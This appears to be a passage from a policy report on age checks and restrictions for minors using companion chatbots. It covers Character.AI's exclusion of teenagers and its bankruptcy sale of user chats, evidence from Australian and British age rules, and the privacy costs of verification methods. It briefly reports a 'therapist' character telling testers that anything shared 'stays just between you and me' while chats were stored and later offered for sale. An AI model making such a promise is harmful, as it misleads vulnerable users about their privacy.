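The rules are broad enough to concern courts elsewhere. "Extreme emotional responses" could include crying over a sad story. The government's stated aims include national security as well as user protection, so the rules also give officials more control over what chatbots may say. An American court would almost certainly treat such a rule as a restriction on content.

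### Restricting content, features, access or data

The table compares the rules already in force. It leaves out Australia's new duty of care and Britain's planned limits on sexual and romantic chatbots.

| Rule | Main approach | What it covers | Age limit | Age check | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian codes | Content | AI services that can produce adult or dangerous material | 18 | Several methods; a birth date alone is not enough | eSafety |
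| Australian social media rule | Access | Accounts on social platforms, not one-to-one chatbots | 16 | Several methods; government ID never compulsory | eSafety |
| UK Online Safety Act | Content | Services where users share content, search services and pornography | 18 | "Highly effective" | Ofcom |
| EU Digital Services Act | Safety duties | Online platforms open to minors | None | Not compulsory; five tests if used | European Commission and national regulators |
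| EU privacy law in Italy | Data | Services that use personal data | 14 for a child's own consent | "Reasonable efforts" | Garante |
| Chinese measures | Features and content | Chatbots for ongoing emotional interaction | 18 | Draft required providers to recognise minors | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

The differences are clearest for a 15-year-old who talks every night to a friendly companion app that never mentions sex or self-harm but always asks her to stay. Australia's codes and Britain's Online Safety Act would allow the conversations to continue, as would Italian data law if the company handled her data properly. The EU could intervene if it proved that the app exploited her age and was likely to do her significant harm. China wrote its rules for this kind of app. Australia's duty of care could also apply if a regulator showed that the company had designed the app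 to foster dependence.

Australia requires an age check or a filter on apps that offer explicit sexual role play, and Britain plans to keep minors out of them. Governments have agreed most readily on sexual content because adult material has had age limits for generations and regulators can recognise it in a single message. Dependence on a chatbot develops over months, so a regulator looking for it would need to know how a child's use had changed and what else was happening in the child's life. That might require reading the child's conversations, which data protection law is partly meant to prevent.

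## What happened after age checks and bans took effect

Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats with its characters a year ago, but hardly anyone seems to have measured whether those minors are better off. The nearest comparisons are Australia's social media rule and Britain's age checks on pornography sites. These have produced more data, but they restrict different products, and most of their results are counts of accounts and visits.

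### How Character.AI removed minors from open-ended chat

Character.AI gave its under-18 users 27 days' notice that it would end their open-ended chats. From 29 October 2025 they could chat for no more than two hours a day, and Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a plan to lower this cap over the following weeks. Blake and colleagues cite a company figure of 75 minutes a day for the average user, so the two-hour cap initially affected only people who chatted much more than average. They also mention anecdotal reports of 14-year-olds who spent over seven hours on the site in a single day. Such a child would have lost more than five hours at once and the rest within four weeks.

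The change affected many teenagers. In Pew's survey, which ended less than three weeks before the announcement, 9% of Americans aged 13 to 17, or about 1.9 million people, used Character.ai. Many probably used it only occasionally, but half of the most engaged members of the company's Discord server were in this age group.

To identify minors, Character.AI combined its own age model with tools from outside firms such as Persona, which also handles ChatGPT's appeals. Futurism's *Scratch That* reports, citing the chief executive, that the model infers age from users' chats and the accounts they connect to the service. It therefore has little data about new users. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported the day after the announcement that child safety advocates praised the move, but that the planned age check was already raising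 questions.

Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the exclusion took effect. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the restriction applies only to users who report that they are under 18, and that children can still easily reach open-ended chat by giving a false birth date. The complaint presents only the state's side, and the company has said that it does more than ask for a birth date. The complaint gives no miss rate, and the company does not appear to have published one.

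### What minors could still do on the site

Character.AI offered minors features in place of open-ended chat, including Stories, in which a user sets up a scene and AI characters act it out with each other. Kentucky alleges that some of these stories depict explicit and romantic relationships and violence.

The complaint is about the content of the stories. For attachment, it matters more that the characters talk to each other rather than to the teenager. A girl who sets up a romance in Stories is more like someone watching a television series than someone with a chatbot boyfriend, because no character asks about her exam or says it missed her. Stories may therefore have reduced the risk of dependence but left the risk of unsuitable content about the same. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the company's public statements do not show how many minors started using the new features and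 how many left.

### Losing a character

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, welcomed the exclusion but told The New York Times that she worried about children who had become emotionally dependent on the characters over several years. She thought the company should work with child psychologists and psychiatrists to understand how suddenly losing the characters would affect these children. The deadline fell two days before Thanksgiving, when American schools close and lonely teenagers may see even fewer people than usual.

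In *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones reported how teenagers reacted in the week the company began to cut them off. Their distress does not by itself show that losing access harmed them, because a boy can be upset when his parents take away his games console without being harmed by it. To find out whether it did, someone would have had to ask the same teenagers a month later how they were sleeping and whom they were talking to.

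Companies have withdrawn or altered AI companions before. Blake and colleagues mention Moxie, a children's robot that its maker abruptly discontinued, and an update to Replika after which users said their companion had had a "lobotomy". Users also protested when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Blake and colleagues consider such harms foreseeable. These episodes show that some people grieve when this happens, but the evidence comes from users who complained publicly, and many Replika and GPT-4o users were adults.

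Namvarpour and colleagues found that outages and changes to the model also upset the young Reddit users they studied. According to the research they review, a company should manage the end of such a relationship by giving users notice, help during the transition and a copy of their chat history. Character.AI gave notice and reduced chat time in stages. Whether to provide a copy of the chats is a harder decision, because a young user could reread them and part from the character at her own pace, but could also use them to rebuild the character on another service the same evening.

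### The company's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than eleven months after it excluded minors. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said that the platform would close if nobody offered to keep it running. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

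Character.AI's finances were already poor before it lost its teenage users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats press reports of the chief executive's court declaration. According to those reports, the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million a month. That would have covered only about half of the computing bill, before any salaries or legal fees. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

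*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's view that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Excluding minors may still have lost the company subscribers, but the reported figures do not divide revenue by age, so the size of any loss cannot be determined from them. The figures also do not show that a healthier company would have struggled to bear the cost of excluding minors.

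In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The sale raises a privacy problem because users' private conversations were among the assets on offer (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company says that the accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. Minors who stayed to make stories would presumably lose those stories too.

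### Accounts removed in Australia

Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s resembles Character.AI's exclusion, but it does not cover one-to-one chatbots. In January 2026, about five weeks after the rule took effect, eSafety announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta removed roughly 550,000 of them from Instagram, Facebook and Threads.

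Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total comes to nearly two accounts per child. We can't tell from this how many children lost social media, because one child can have accounts on five platforms and some of the accounts may already have been inactive.

Most children could still have an account even after platforms remove a large number of them. Suppose a 14-year-old has accounts on three platforms, and each platform has a 70% chance of finding and removing hers. If the three chances are independent, she has about a 66% chance of keeping at least one account (1 − 0.7³). In practice they are not quite independent, because a girl who looks 19 will probably get past all three, so the true chance would be lower. The example also leaves out the possibility that she opens a new account with a false birth date, which would raise her chance of having one.

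To learn how many under-16s still have an account, researchers have to ask the children or their parents. Parents may not know, and a child may not want to admit to having an account while a parent is in the room. eSafety's figure of 4.7 million shows that platforms acted on a large scale, but not how many children stayed off social media.

### Visits to British pornography sites

Britain began to enforce its "highly effective" age checks for pornography in July 2025. In October, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said that visits from Britain had fallen by 77%. Ofcom said that visitors to pornography sites in general had fallen by about a third. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the size of the gap suggests that many people left Pornhub for other sites.

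Some visitors kept using the sites through VPNs. According to Ofcom, the number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day more than doubled, from about 650,000 before the checks to a peak of about 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. A man in Leeds whose VPN makes him appear to be in Norway is no longer counted as a British visitor, even if he watches the same videos as before. The fall in visits is therefore an upper estimate of how many people stopped. The VPN figures are also ambiguous, because many people use VPNs for work or general privacy.

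Neither set of numbers separates minors from adults. If minors made up a tenth of Pornhub's British visitors, stopping them all would account for only 10 of the 77 percentage points. Adults who did not want to prove their age would account for the rest. A chatbot company that asked everyone for proof of age might see a similar fall without learning anything about its teenage users.

### How the checks held up against evasion

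For *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), security researchers Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari of the Politecnico di Milano tested the age checks on pornography sites. They merged lists of the 100 most visited sites in each of four countries and removed sites that did not fit, such as dating services. They then visited the remaining 154 sites as if from each country and recorded whether an age check appeared.

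| Country | Sites with an age check, out of 154 | Share | Sites offering a face scan | Sites offering an ID check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | 45% | 60 | 14 |
| France | 38 | 25% | 36 | 5 |
| Germany | 7 | 5% | 6 | 5 |
| Italy | 4 | 3% | 3 | 2 |

Germany has required age checks for pornography for more than 20 years, yet only seven of the 154 sites showed one to a German visitor. Passing a law evidently does not make foreign or unwilling sites comply. The shares need some caution because the list pools four countries and so includes sites that few people in any one of them visit. In Britain, however, checks were missing even from some of the most popular sites. A British teenager who tried three of the 154 sites at random would have about a 9% chance (0.448³) of being asked for proof of age on all three.

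The researchers then tried to get past the checks they had found. Ten of the 15 companies that supplied the checks offered face scans, and all ten accepted false evidence in at least one test. The researchers used three approaches and gave themselves up to three attempts each time. The approach that needed the least technical skill worked on five of the ten suppliers, and the other two worked on seven and nine.

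Most of these failures have little to do with the accuracy of age estimates. A program can estimate the age of a face perfectly and still let a child in if it cannot detect whether that face belongs to a live person in front of the camera. NIST's accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness. Lavermicocca and colleagues also tested other methods and how websites use the results, and concluded that most methods, including a document combined with a selfie, are "largely ineffective in practice". They did not test the tickets that French shops may sell to adults after checking their ID, because they could not find a shop that sold them.

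These results are strong evidence of what is possible, but they do not show how many 15-year-olds get through, because the testers were professionals who set out to break the systems. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may only want to stop children from reaching pornography by accident or with little effort, which even a weak check can do for a ten-year-old who follows a link. They argue that a check should achieve more if it demands sensitive data from every adult. This seems right for services that collect faces or documents, but less so for methods that collect almost nothing.

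A teenager attached to a chatbot is likely to try harder to get past an age check than a child who stumbles on a website, because she wants to reach one particular character and has a reason to keep trying. But chatbot users have accounts and come back, so the service can keep looking for signs of age after the first check, while a pornography site often has no information about a visitor except that he passed. The study's results apply most directly to the face scans that chatbot services use for appeals, although Persona was not among the 15 suppliers. They provide little evidence about age inference.

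### Whether restrictions move minors elsewhere

Opponents of restrictions often predict that minors will move to services with fewer protections. Shortly before Character.AI's announcement, Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) warned that rules could push children towards foreign companies that regulators cannot reach, or towards free models that they can run on their own computers with few limits. It also suggested that minors would leave a teen version if they found it inferior.

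The article bases its forecast on pornography sites. After age-check laws took effect in Louisiana and other American states, some users turned to VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the laws. In Britain, sites without checks gained many visitors in the first month.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues, provides the best measurements. It compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with a weighted average of searches in other states, which had previously followed the same pattern. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than this comparison predicted. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs were 24% higher.

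So displacement certainly happens with pornography. The percentages cannot show what share of users moved, because each has a different starting point and a search does not always lead to a visit. They also cover people of all ages. Adults may well move more readily than children, since they have a legal right to see what they are looking for, but a determined 16-year-old can run the same searches.

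A restriction can reduce total harm even if many minors move to another service. If a share m of those who lose a service move to another and the rest stop, total harm falls when m × k is less than h, where h is the average harm the old service did to each minor who lost it and k is the average harm the new one does to each minor who moves. For total harm to rise, the new service would have to be more than twice as harmful if half of them move, or more than 1.25 times as harmful if 80% move. This calculation leaves out any benefits of the old service and the distress of losing it, both of which would count against the restriction.

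For companion chatbots, nobody seems to have measured either m or k. There are reasons to expect a large m. Most of the active young users on Character.AI's Discord server had made their own characters, which they could write again elsewhere. Most American teenagers were also already using ChatGPT before the exclusion, so many had another chatbot available. But a character with a year of shared conversations is harder to replace than a pornographic video, so pornography may be a poor guide here. A teenager might give up instead of starting again.

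The size of k depends on where former Character.AI users went. When De Freitas and colleagues tested how apps respond to a goodbye, PolyBuzz used tactics to keep the user talking more than twice as often as Character.AI did, while the wellness app Flourish never did. A girl who moved to PolyBuzz probably ended up on a worse app. One who moved to ChatGPT later got a version that refuses romantic role play, though it still invites her to keep chatting. A ten-minute survey of former Character.AI users could show which move was more common.

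### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Comparing the same measure before and after a change works well when the effect is large and quick and nothing else could explain it. When VPN use doubles within weeks of a new age check, the check is almost certainly the cause. Loneliness and depression change slowly and for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence of how a check or ban affected them.

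Suppose researchers had scored the loneliness of 17-year-old Character.AI users from 0 to 100 in October 2025 and again the next spring, and the average had fallen from 50 to 46. The exclusion might have helped, but the change of season or the teenagers being half a year older might also explain the drop. And if they had joined the study during an especially bad month, most would have felt better later whatever the company did.

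A control group helps to remove these other explanations. Users aged 18 lived through the same months but kept their chats. If their average had fallen from 49 to 47, the estimated effect of the exclusion would be the difference between the two changes:

(46 − 50) − (47 − 49) = −2

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. That assumption is doubtful here because many 18-year-olds are about to leave school. Users aged 17 in a country that had no restriction would be a better control, but Character.AI excluded minors everywhere at once.

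A study that ignores evasion will also underestimate how much the exclusion helped or harmed the teenagers who lost access. If 30% of the 17-year-olds had kept their chats by claiming to be adults, the average change of −2 would come entirely from the other 70%, and the effect on them would be about −2.9 (−2 ÷ 0.7).

The effect of Character.AI's exclusion of under-18s would be hard to isolate even with good data. Dataconomy reports that use by under-18s had already declined after earlier safety features, so some of any later decline would probably have happened without the exclusion. The company also changed its product for adults. According to Bot Mutiny, it added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it adapted openly available models instead of developing its own. The website had about 184 million visits a month when the exclusion took effect. If that figure later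 fell, the cause might have been the loss of teenagers, adults leaving because of the other changes, or both.

### The health outcomes nobody has measured

The results available so far are counts of accounts, visits, searches and successful evasions. They do not show whether loneliness, sleep, depression or time spent with friends changed after a restriction among minors who used chatbots. They also do not cover what minors may have lost, such as a place to calm down at night or try out a different name.

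Deaths are the outcome that matters most to the families who campaigned for these rules, but the hardest one to use in judging whether the rules worked. At the national rate, about 114 of Character.ai's 1.9 million American teenage users would die by suicide in a year even if the service had no effect. A number that size typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so researchers could not tell a 10% fall from ordinary fluctuation. Death records also do not include which chatbot someone used, so nobody could count the deaths in this group.

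Sleep and loneliness are much easier to study, because every teenager in a survey has a score for them and a few thousand answers are enough to detect small changes. The next chance to measure them properly comes when New York's ban on companion features for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, since neighbouring New Jersey has no such ban. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states before that date and again in the summer, then compare the changes. They would need the first answers within weeks. They would also need chatbot companies to apply New York's rules only in New York. A company might find it simpler to change its chatbot nationwide, which would leave the researchers without a control group.

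## What age checks cost in privacy and access

Researchers do not yet know whether age checks make young chatbot users healthier, but some of the drawbacks are already clear. People who prove their age give someone new information about themselves, and how much they reveal depends on the method and on how the result reaches the chatbot company.

### Three routes from the check to the chatbot

In what Lueks and colleagues call the online architecture, the check takes place just before someone uses a restricted service. The chatbot company sends the user to an outside firm, which examines his driving licence or face and reports back. The firm learns which service he is about to use. Lueks and colleagues think this leak is close to impossible to prevent, because the check and the visit happen together. If a bank confirms his age instead, it learns that he is signing up for a romantic chatbot.

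In a device-based system, the phone checks its owner's age once, stores the answer and passes it to any app that requests it. If the phone does the whole check itself, no new company sees the owner's ID document or face. But the chatbot company has to trust the phone, because it cannot tell whether the answer is valid. California's age signal works this way, except that nobody has to verify the birth date it is based on.

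In the credential-based architecture, an issuer such as a bank or a government office checks a user's age once and gives their phone a credential, a digital file with the issuer's electronic signature. The phone then proves the user's age to each service without contacting the issuer. The service can check the signature, so it does not have to trust the phone.

| Method | What the checker sees | What the chatbot company receives |
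|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie, through an outside firm | Name, birth date, portrait, face, and which service asked | The result, sometimes with more details |
| Face scan, through an outside firm | The face, and which service asked | The result |
| Login through a bank | Which service the customer is using | The age, sometimes with a name or full birth date |
| Age inference by the chatbot company | Account history, hours of use and perhaps the conversations | No new data, but a reason to keep more |
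| Age signal | The phone's maker holds the birth date entered at set-up | An age band |
| Zero-knowledge credential | The issuer sees evidence of age once, but not where its customer uses the credential | Proof that the user is over 18 |

### How a zero-knowledge credential works

The method in the table's last row reveals the least. Suppose a woman wants the adult version of a chatbot:

1. **Issue.** She logs in to her bank, which already knows her birth date. The bank signs a file containing the date. Only the bank can produce this signature, but anyone can check it.
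2. **Store.** A wallet app on her phone keeps the file.
3. **Prove.** The chatbot company asks whether she is over 18 and sends a fresh random number. The wallet uses it to compute a proof that it holds a date signed by the bank and that the date is at least 18 years ago. On 5 December 2026, that means 5 December 2008 or earlier. Neither the date nor the signature leaves her phone.
4. **Check.** The company tests the proof with the bank's public key, a number that the bank publishes for this purpose. It learns that she is over 18 and which bank vouched for her. A copy of the proof would be useless tomorrow, because the random number would be different.

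It may seem impossible to prove that you have something without showing it. The simplest proof of this kind shows that someone knows a secret number. In this toy example, every result is the remainder after division by 23:

- The wallet's secret is 6. The matching public number is 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves 8.
- The wallet picks a random number, 3, and sends 5³ = 125, which leaves 10.
- The service replies with a random challenge, 2.
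- The wallet answers 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
- The service checks that 5¹⁵ equals 10 × 8². Both leave 19, so the answer is right.

The service sees the 15 but not the random 3 used to produce it, so it cannot work out the 6. Someone who did not know the 6 could guess one challenge in advance and prepare an answer to it, but could not answer the others. Anyone could find a secret this small by trial and error, so real systems use enormous numbers. These systems also extend the method to signatures and to comparisons between dates.

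Lueks and colleagues want a credential to reveal only the fact that the service needs, prevent the issuer from learning where people use it, and prevent services from recognising a returning user by her proofs. A simpler design gives each user a batch of single-use vouchers with serial numbers. The vouchers hide her name and birth date, but an issuer that obtained the used ones could match the serial numbers to its customers.

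The European Union's rules for its planned digital identity wallet require all three protections. The EU's age verification app is a separate, simpler "mini wallet". Lueks and colleagues reported in March 2026 that five member states were piloting the app, and criticised it because it did not guarantee that nobody could link a person's uses of it. In 2025, Google proposed another design that builds the proof directly from data in a modern passport or identity card and needs no issuer. Lueks and colleagues caution that it relies on very recent cryptography that other experts have yet to verify.

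Adults can lend their age credentials to minors, and no credential can prevent this. A 19-year-old can set up his younger sister's phone with his credential in a few minutes, and she can then pass every check until it expires. Lueks and colleagues point out that stronger cryptography would not help, because it proves that the credential is genuine but cannot show who is holding the phone. Strong privacy also makes lending harder to detect, because a service that cannot recognise returning users cannot tell that one credential has opened 500 accounts. Lavermicocca and colleagues mention research on tying a credential to one device or one person's body, but say that this can make users identifiable again.

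A credential also doesn't remove the information the chatbot company already has about a user, such as her email address, payment card and everything she types, but it keeps her identity document out of those records.

### When the evidence leaks

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at an outside firm that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that the attackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have far more, which Discord disputed. Many of these users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. ChatGPT also uses an outside firm, Persona, for appeals about age.

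Discord had asked only a minority of its users for documents. A law that made every adult upload one would create much larger stores of them. Lavermicocca and colleagues list two similar leaks, one at an age-verification supplier in 2024 and one at Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men. They also describe data breaches at adult sites, such as the 2015 theft of records from Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, which exposed details of roughly 36 million users, including their sexual preferences and relationship status. Companion chatbots may hold equally sensitive material, in the user's own words.

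Suppliers of age checks reply that they keep almost no data. Yoti says it deletes each image instantly and passes on only the estimated age, and Australia's trial treated face-based estimation as privacy-friendly. Lueks and colleagues disagree with the trial because people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password, and usually cannot confirm that a company deleted their pictures. Lueks and colleagues accept that audits can limit the damage.

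The doubts have some basis in practice. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite investigations that found some age checks on European pornography sites sent selfie videos to external servers. Another investigation found advertising identifiers in the software of suppliers that claimed to put privacy first. These cases show that regulators need to inspect suppliers, though not that most suppliers break their promises.

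### Reading conversations to guess an age

Age inference lets a chatbot company estimate a user's age without checking documents or faces, but the company can draw on unusually intimate data to do so. OpenAI did not mention the text of conversations when it announced the signals ChatGPT uses to predict age, but the Youth AI Safety Institute lists conversation topics among them. Character.AI's model reportedly uses chats.

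Text is probably the most revealing signal, so a company that wants to miss fewer minors has a reason to analyse more of what people write. Lueks and colleagues warn that inferring age also gives companies an excuse to keep data they would otherwise have to delete. They still consider inference acceptable when the service analyses its own records, since no new company sees them. That is reasonable with regard to disclosure, but the records would be safer if the company kept only its conclusion, such as "probably under 18", and deleted the text on its usual schedule.

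Parental alerts also reveal private conversations, including ones about self-harm that a child may have told nobody else about. Lueks and colleagues warn that parental controls can harm LGBTQ+ children who look for support without their parents' knowledge. A question about sexuality would not by itself trigger one of OpenAI's alerts, but if a boy told ChatGPT that he had been hurting himself since his father found out that he is gay, the alert could go to his father.

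### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and some users talk to its characters for months. When the company filed for bankruptcy, these stored chats became an asset it could sell.

On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy to require that any sale protect consumers and children. They were concerned that a buyer could undo the company's restrictions on minors, which were voluntary, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 18 November, the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that the state had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of chats and personal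 data.

The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale included more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats were sexual. In others, users told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Jones reports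 that one such character told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and, if Character.AI had flagged the user, any risk score it had assigned. A company might create such a score to protect a troubled user, but in a bankruptcy a stranger can use it to identify troubled users.

The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information for money. The attorneys general complained that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and that the buyer could resell the data. They also cited a federal law that forbids companies to share the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They asked the court to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data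 out of any sale.

The auction took place on 1 December, 27 days after the court approved the bidding rules set out in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won by bidding more than three times its first offer. The company denies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform, and user information has to move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. No accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, will be transferred. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

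The company's argument has some force, since deleting everything would take characters away from people who are attached to them. But its promise about minors is narrower than what the attorneys general asked for. Their objection covers chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 is an adult now, so her account is no longer an under-18 account.

The promise also depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If one minor in five had registered as an adult without being detected, the 2.1 million accounts would be only 80% of those held by minors, and about 525,000 more would pass to the buyer. That rate is an assumption, but some minors certainly lie about their age.

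The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones argues that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how they were built. If Character.AI trained a model on a girl's chats, leaving her account out of the sale would not remove what the model had learned from them.

### Who gets shut out

Checks that require an identity document exclude some adults as well as children. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also less likely to have a document that the check accepts. People with an accepted document may still lack a phone with a good camera or be unable to follow the steps.

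A face scan helps many of these people, but not all. With a threshold of 25, one of the most accurate programs NIST tested stopped 12.6% of adults. If 11% of those had no photo ID, about 1.4% of adults, or between 3 and 4 million Americans, would have no way to prove their age. The true share would probably be higher, because young adults are the most likely both to fail the scan and to lack a licence. Groups whose ages the software tends to underestimate would also be overrepresented among those shut out.

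Offering several ways to prove age excludes fewer people but can leave them with unequal privacy. Lueks and colleagues imagine a German citizen who proves her age with a credential that reveals almost nothing, while a visitor has to upload a passport and someone else cannot get in at all. The consequences of failing a chatbot's age check depend on what the check restricts. An adult stuck in ChatGPT's teen version can still get help with a job application, but under a ban on companions for minors, an adult who could not prove his age would lose access to his companion chatbot altogether.

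### Anonymity and wider uses

An age check is tedious, so services and users both have a reason to store the result, usually in an account. Lueks and colleagues expect this to reduce privacy most on sites that people now visit without an account. Companion apps usually require one, but people can use ChatGPT without signing up, which may matter to a woman who wants to ask about a violent husband. If a law required OpenAI to know every user's age, its easiest way to comply would be to end anonymous use.

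German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically feasible and reasonable, and Lueks and colleagues think compulsory accounts may conflict with it. According to Lavermicocca and colleagues, France and Italy require pornography sites to offer at least one age-check option with "double anonymity", which prevents any single party from linking a person's identity to the visit. Most other regulators treat this as good practice.

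A government that has built a system for checking ages can use it for other things. It could add subjects to the restricted list, and Lueks and colleagues note that some countries already censor material on reproductive health and gender identity in the name of protecting children. It could also restrict a whole service because of a small part of it. They give Wikipedia as an example, but a general chatbot is a better one because it can discuss any subject. A system that proves age could also prove nationality, gender or legal residence, and they see no technical way to limit it to age.

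These warnings are about what governments might do, and none is specific to chatbots. Legislators can also set limits in advance. Lueks and colleagues propose that laws prohibit keeping data after the check and specify the protections a credential must provide, because providers of very different systems can all claim to comply with general phrases such as "privacy by design". They also worry about commercial power, since Google, Apple and Meta already hold identity data on many people and could become the companies that vouch for everyone's age.

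### What people accept

Most people support age checks, but fewer are willing to take one. Lueks and colleagues cite surveys in which 78% of adults in both Australia and Britain supported checks for pornography, and 71% of American adults favoured them for social media. But in a 2025 British poll, only 37% said they would show proof of age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app. Two thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company.

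People object to some methods more than others. In a large Australian study from 2024, two thirds of adults were comfortable with showing an ID card, 38% with a face scan or voice recording, and only 16% with software that guessed their age from their online activity. But Lueks and colleagues report that people in the same study preferred a face scan to showing an ID document, so it is unclear which of the two people prefer. Single-use tokens, which prove age and nothing else, were the most acceptable method in every age group.

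These surveys did not ask about chatbots. The figure for dating apps may be the closest guide to companion chatbots, because both involve intimate conversations. People can also act differently from how they answer a survey when they have to pass a check to get something they want. Still, ChatGPT's default method is the one that Australians disliked most. OpenAI probably chose it because it is the only method that most users never notice.

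### Which methods Lueks and colleagues prefer

Lueks and colleagues conclude that no current method can be highly effective, cause few side effects and win public acceptance all at once. They reason that minors can get round intrusive and unintrusive checks alike, so a slightly less reliable method that does much less damage is the better choice. They rank the methods in this order:

1. Parental controls on the child's own device, which send no identity data to anyone.
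2. Age checks that the device carries out itself, so that the service receives only the result.
3. Credentials with zero-knowledge proofs, which also work on desktop computers.

Where criminal law forbids giving something to minors, as with pornography, they consider parental controls insufficient and credentials the minimum, because the service needs proof that somebody checked the user's age. They recommend against sending identity documents or images of faces to an outside firm at the moment of use.

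Parental controls, the first choice of Lueks and colleagues, have the weakest evidence of benefit. They cite a survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. An internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision tools made little measurable difference to compulsive use of social media. Lueks and colleagues acknowledge these limits and rank parental controls first mainly because the controls do so little harm to everyone else.

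The ranking fits chatbots less well than websites. A parent who blocks ChatGPT also removes its help with homework, while blocking a pornography site takes nothing useful away. A signal from the device, the second choice in the ranking, is more attractive for chatbots because it would let the service switch to a teen mode instead of being blocked. The argument that all checks are equally easy to evade is also weaker for a service with accounts, which can keep looking for signs of age after the first check.
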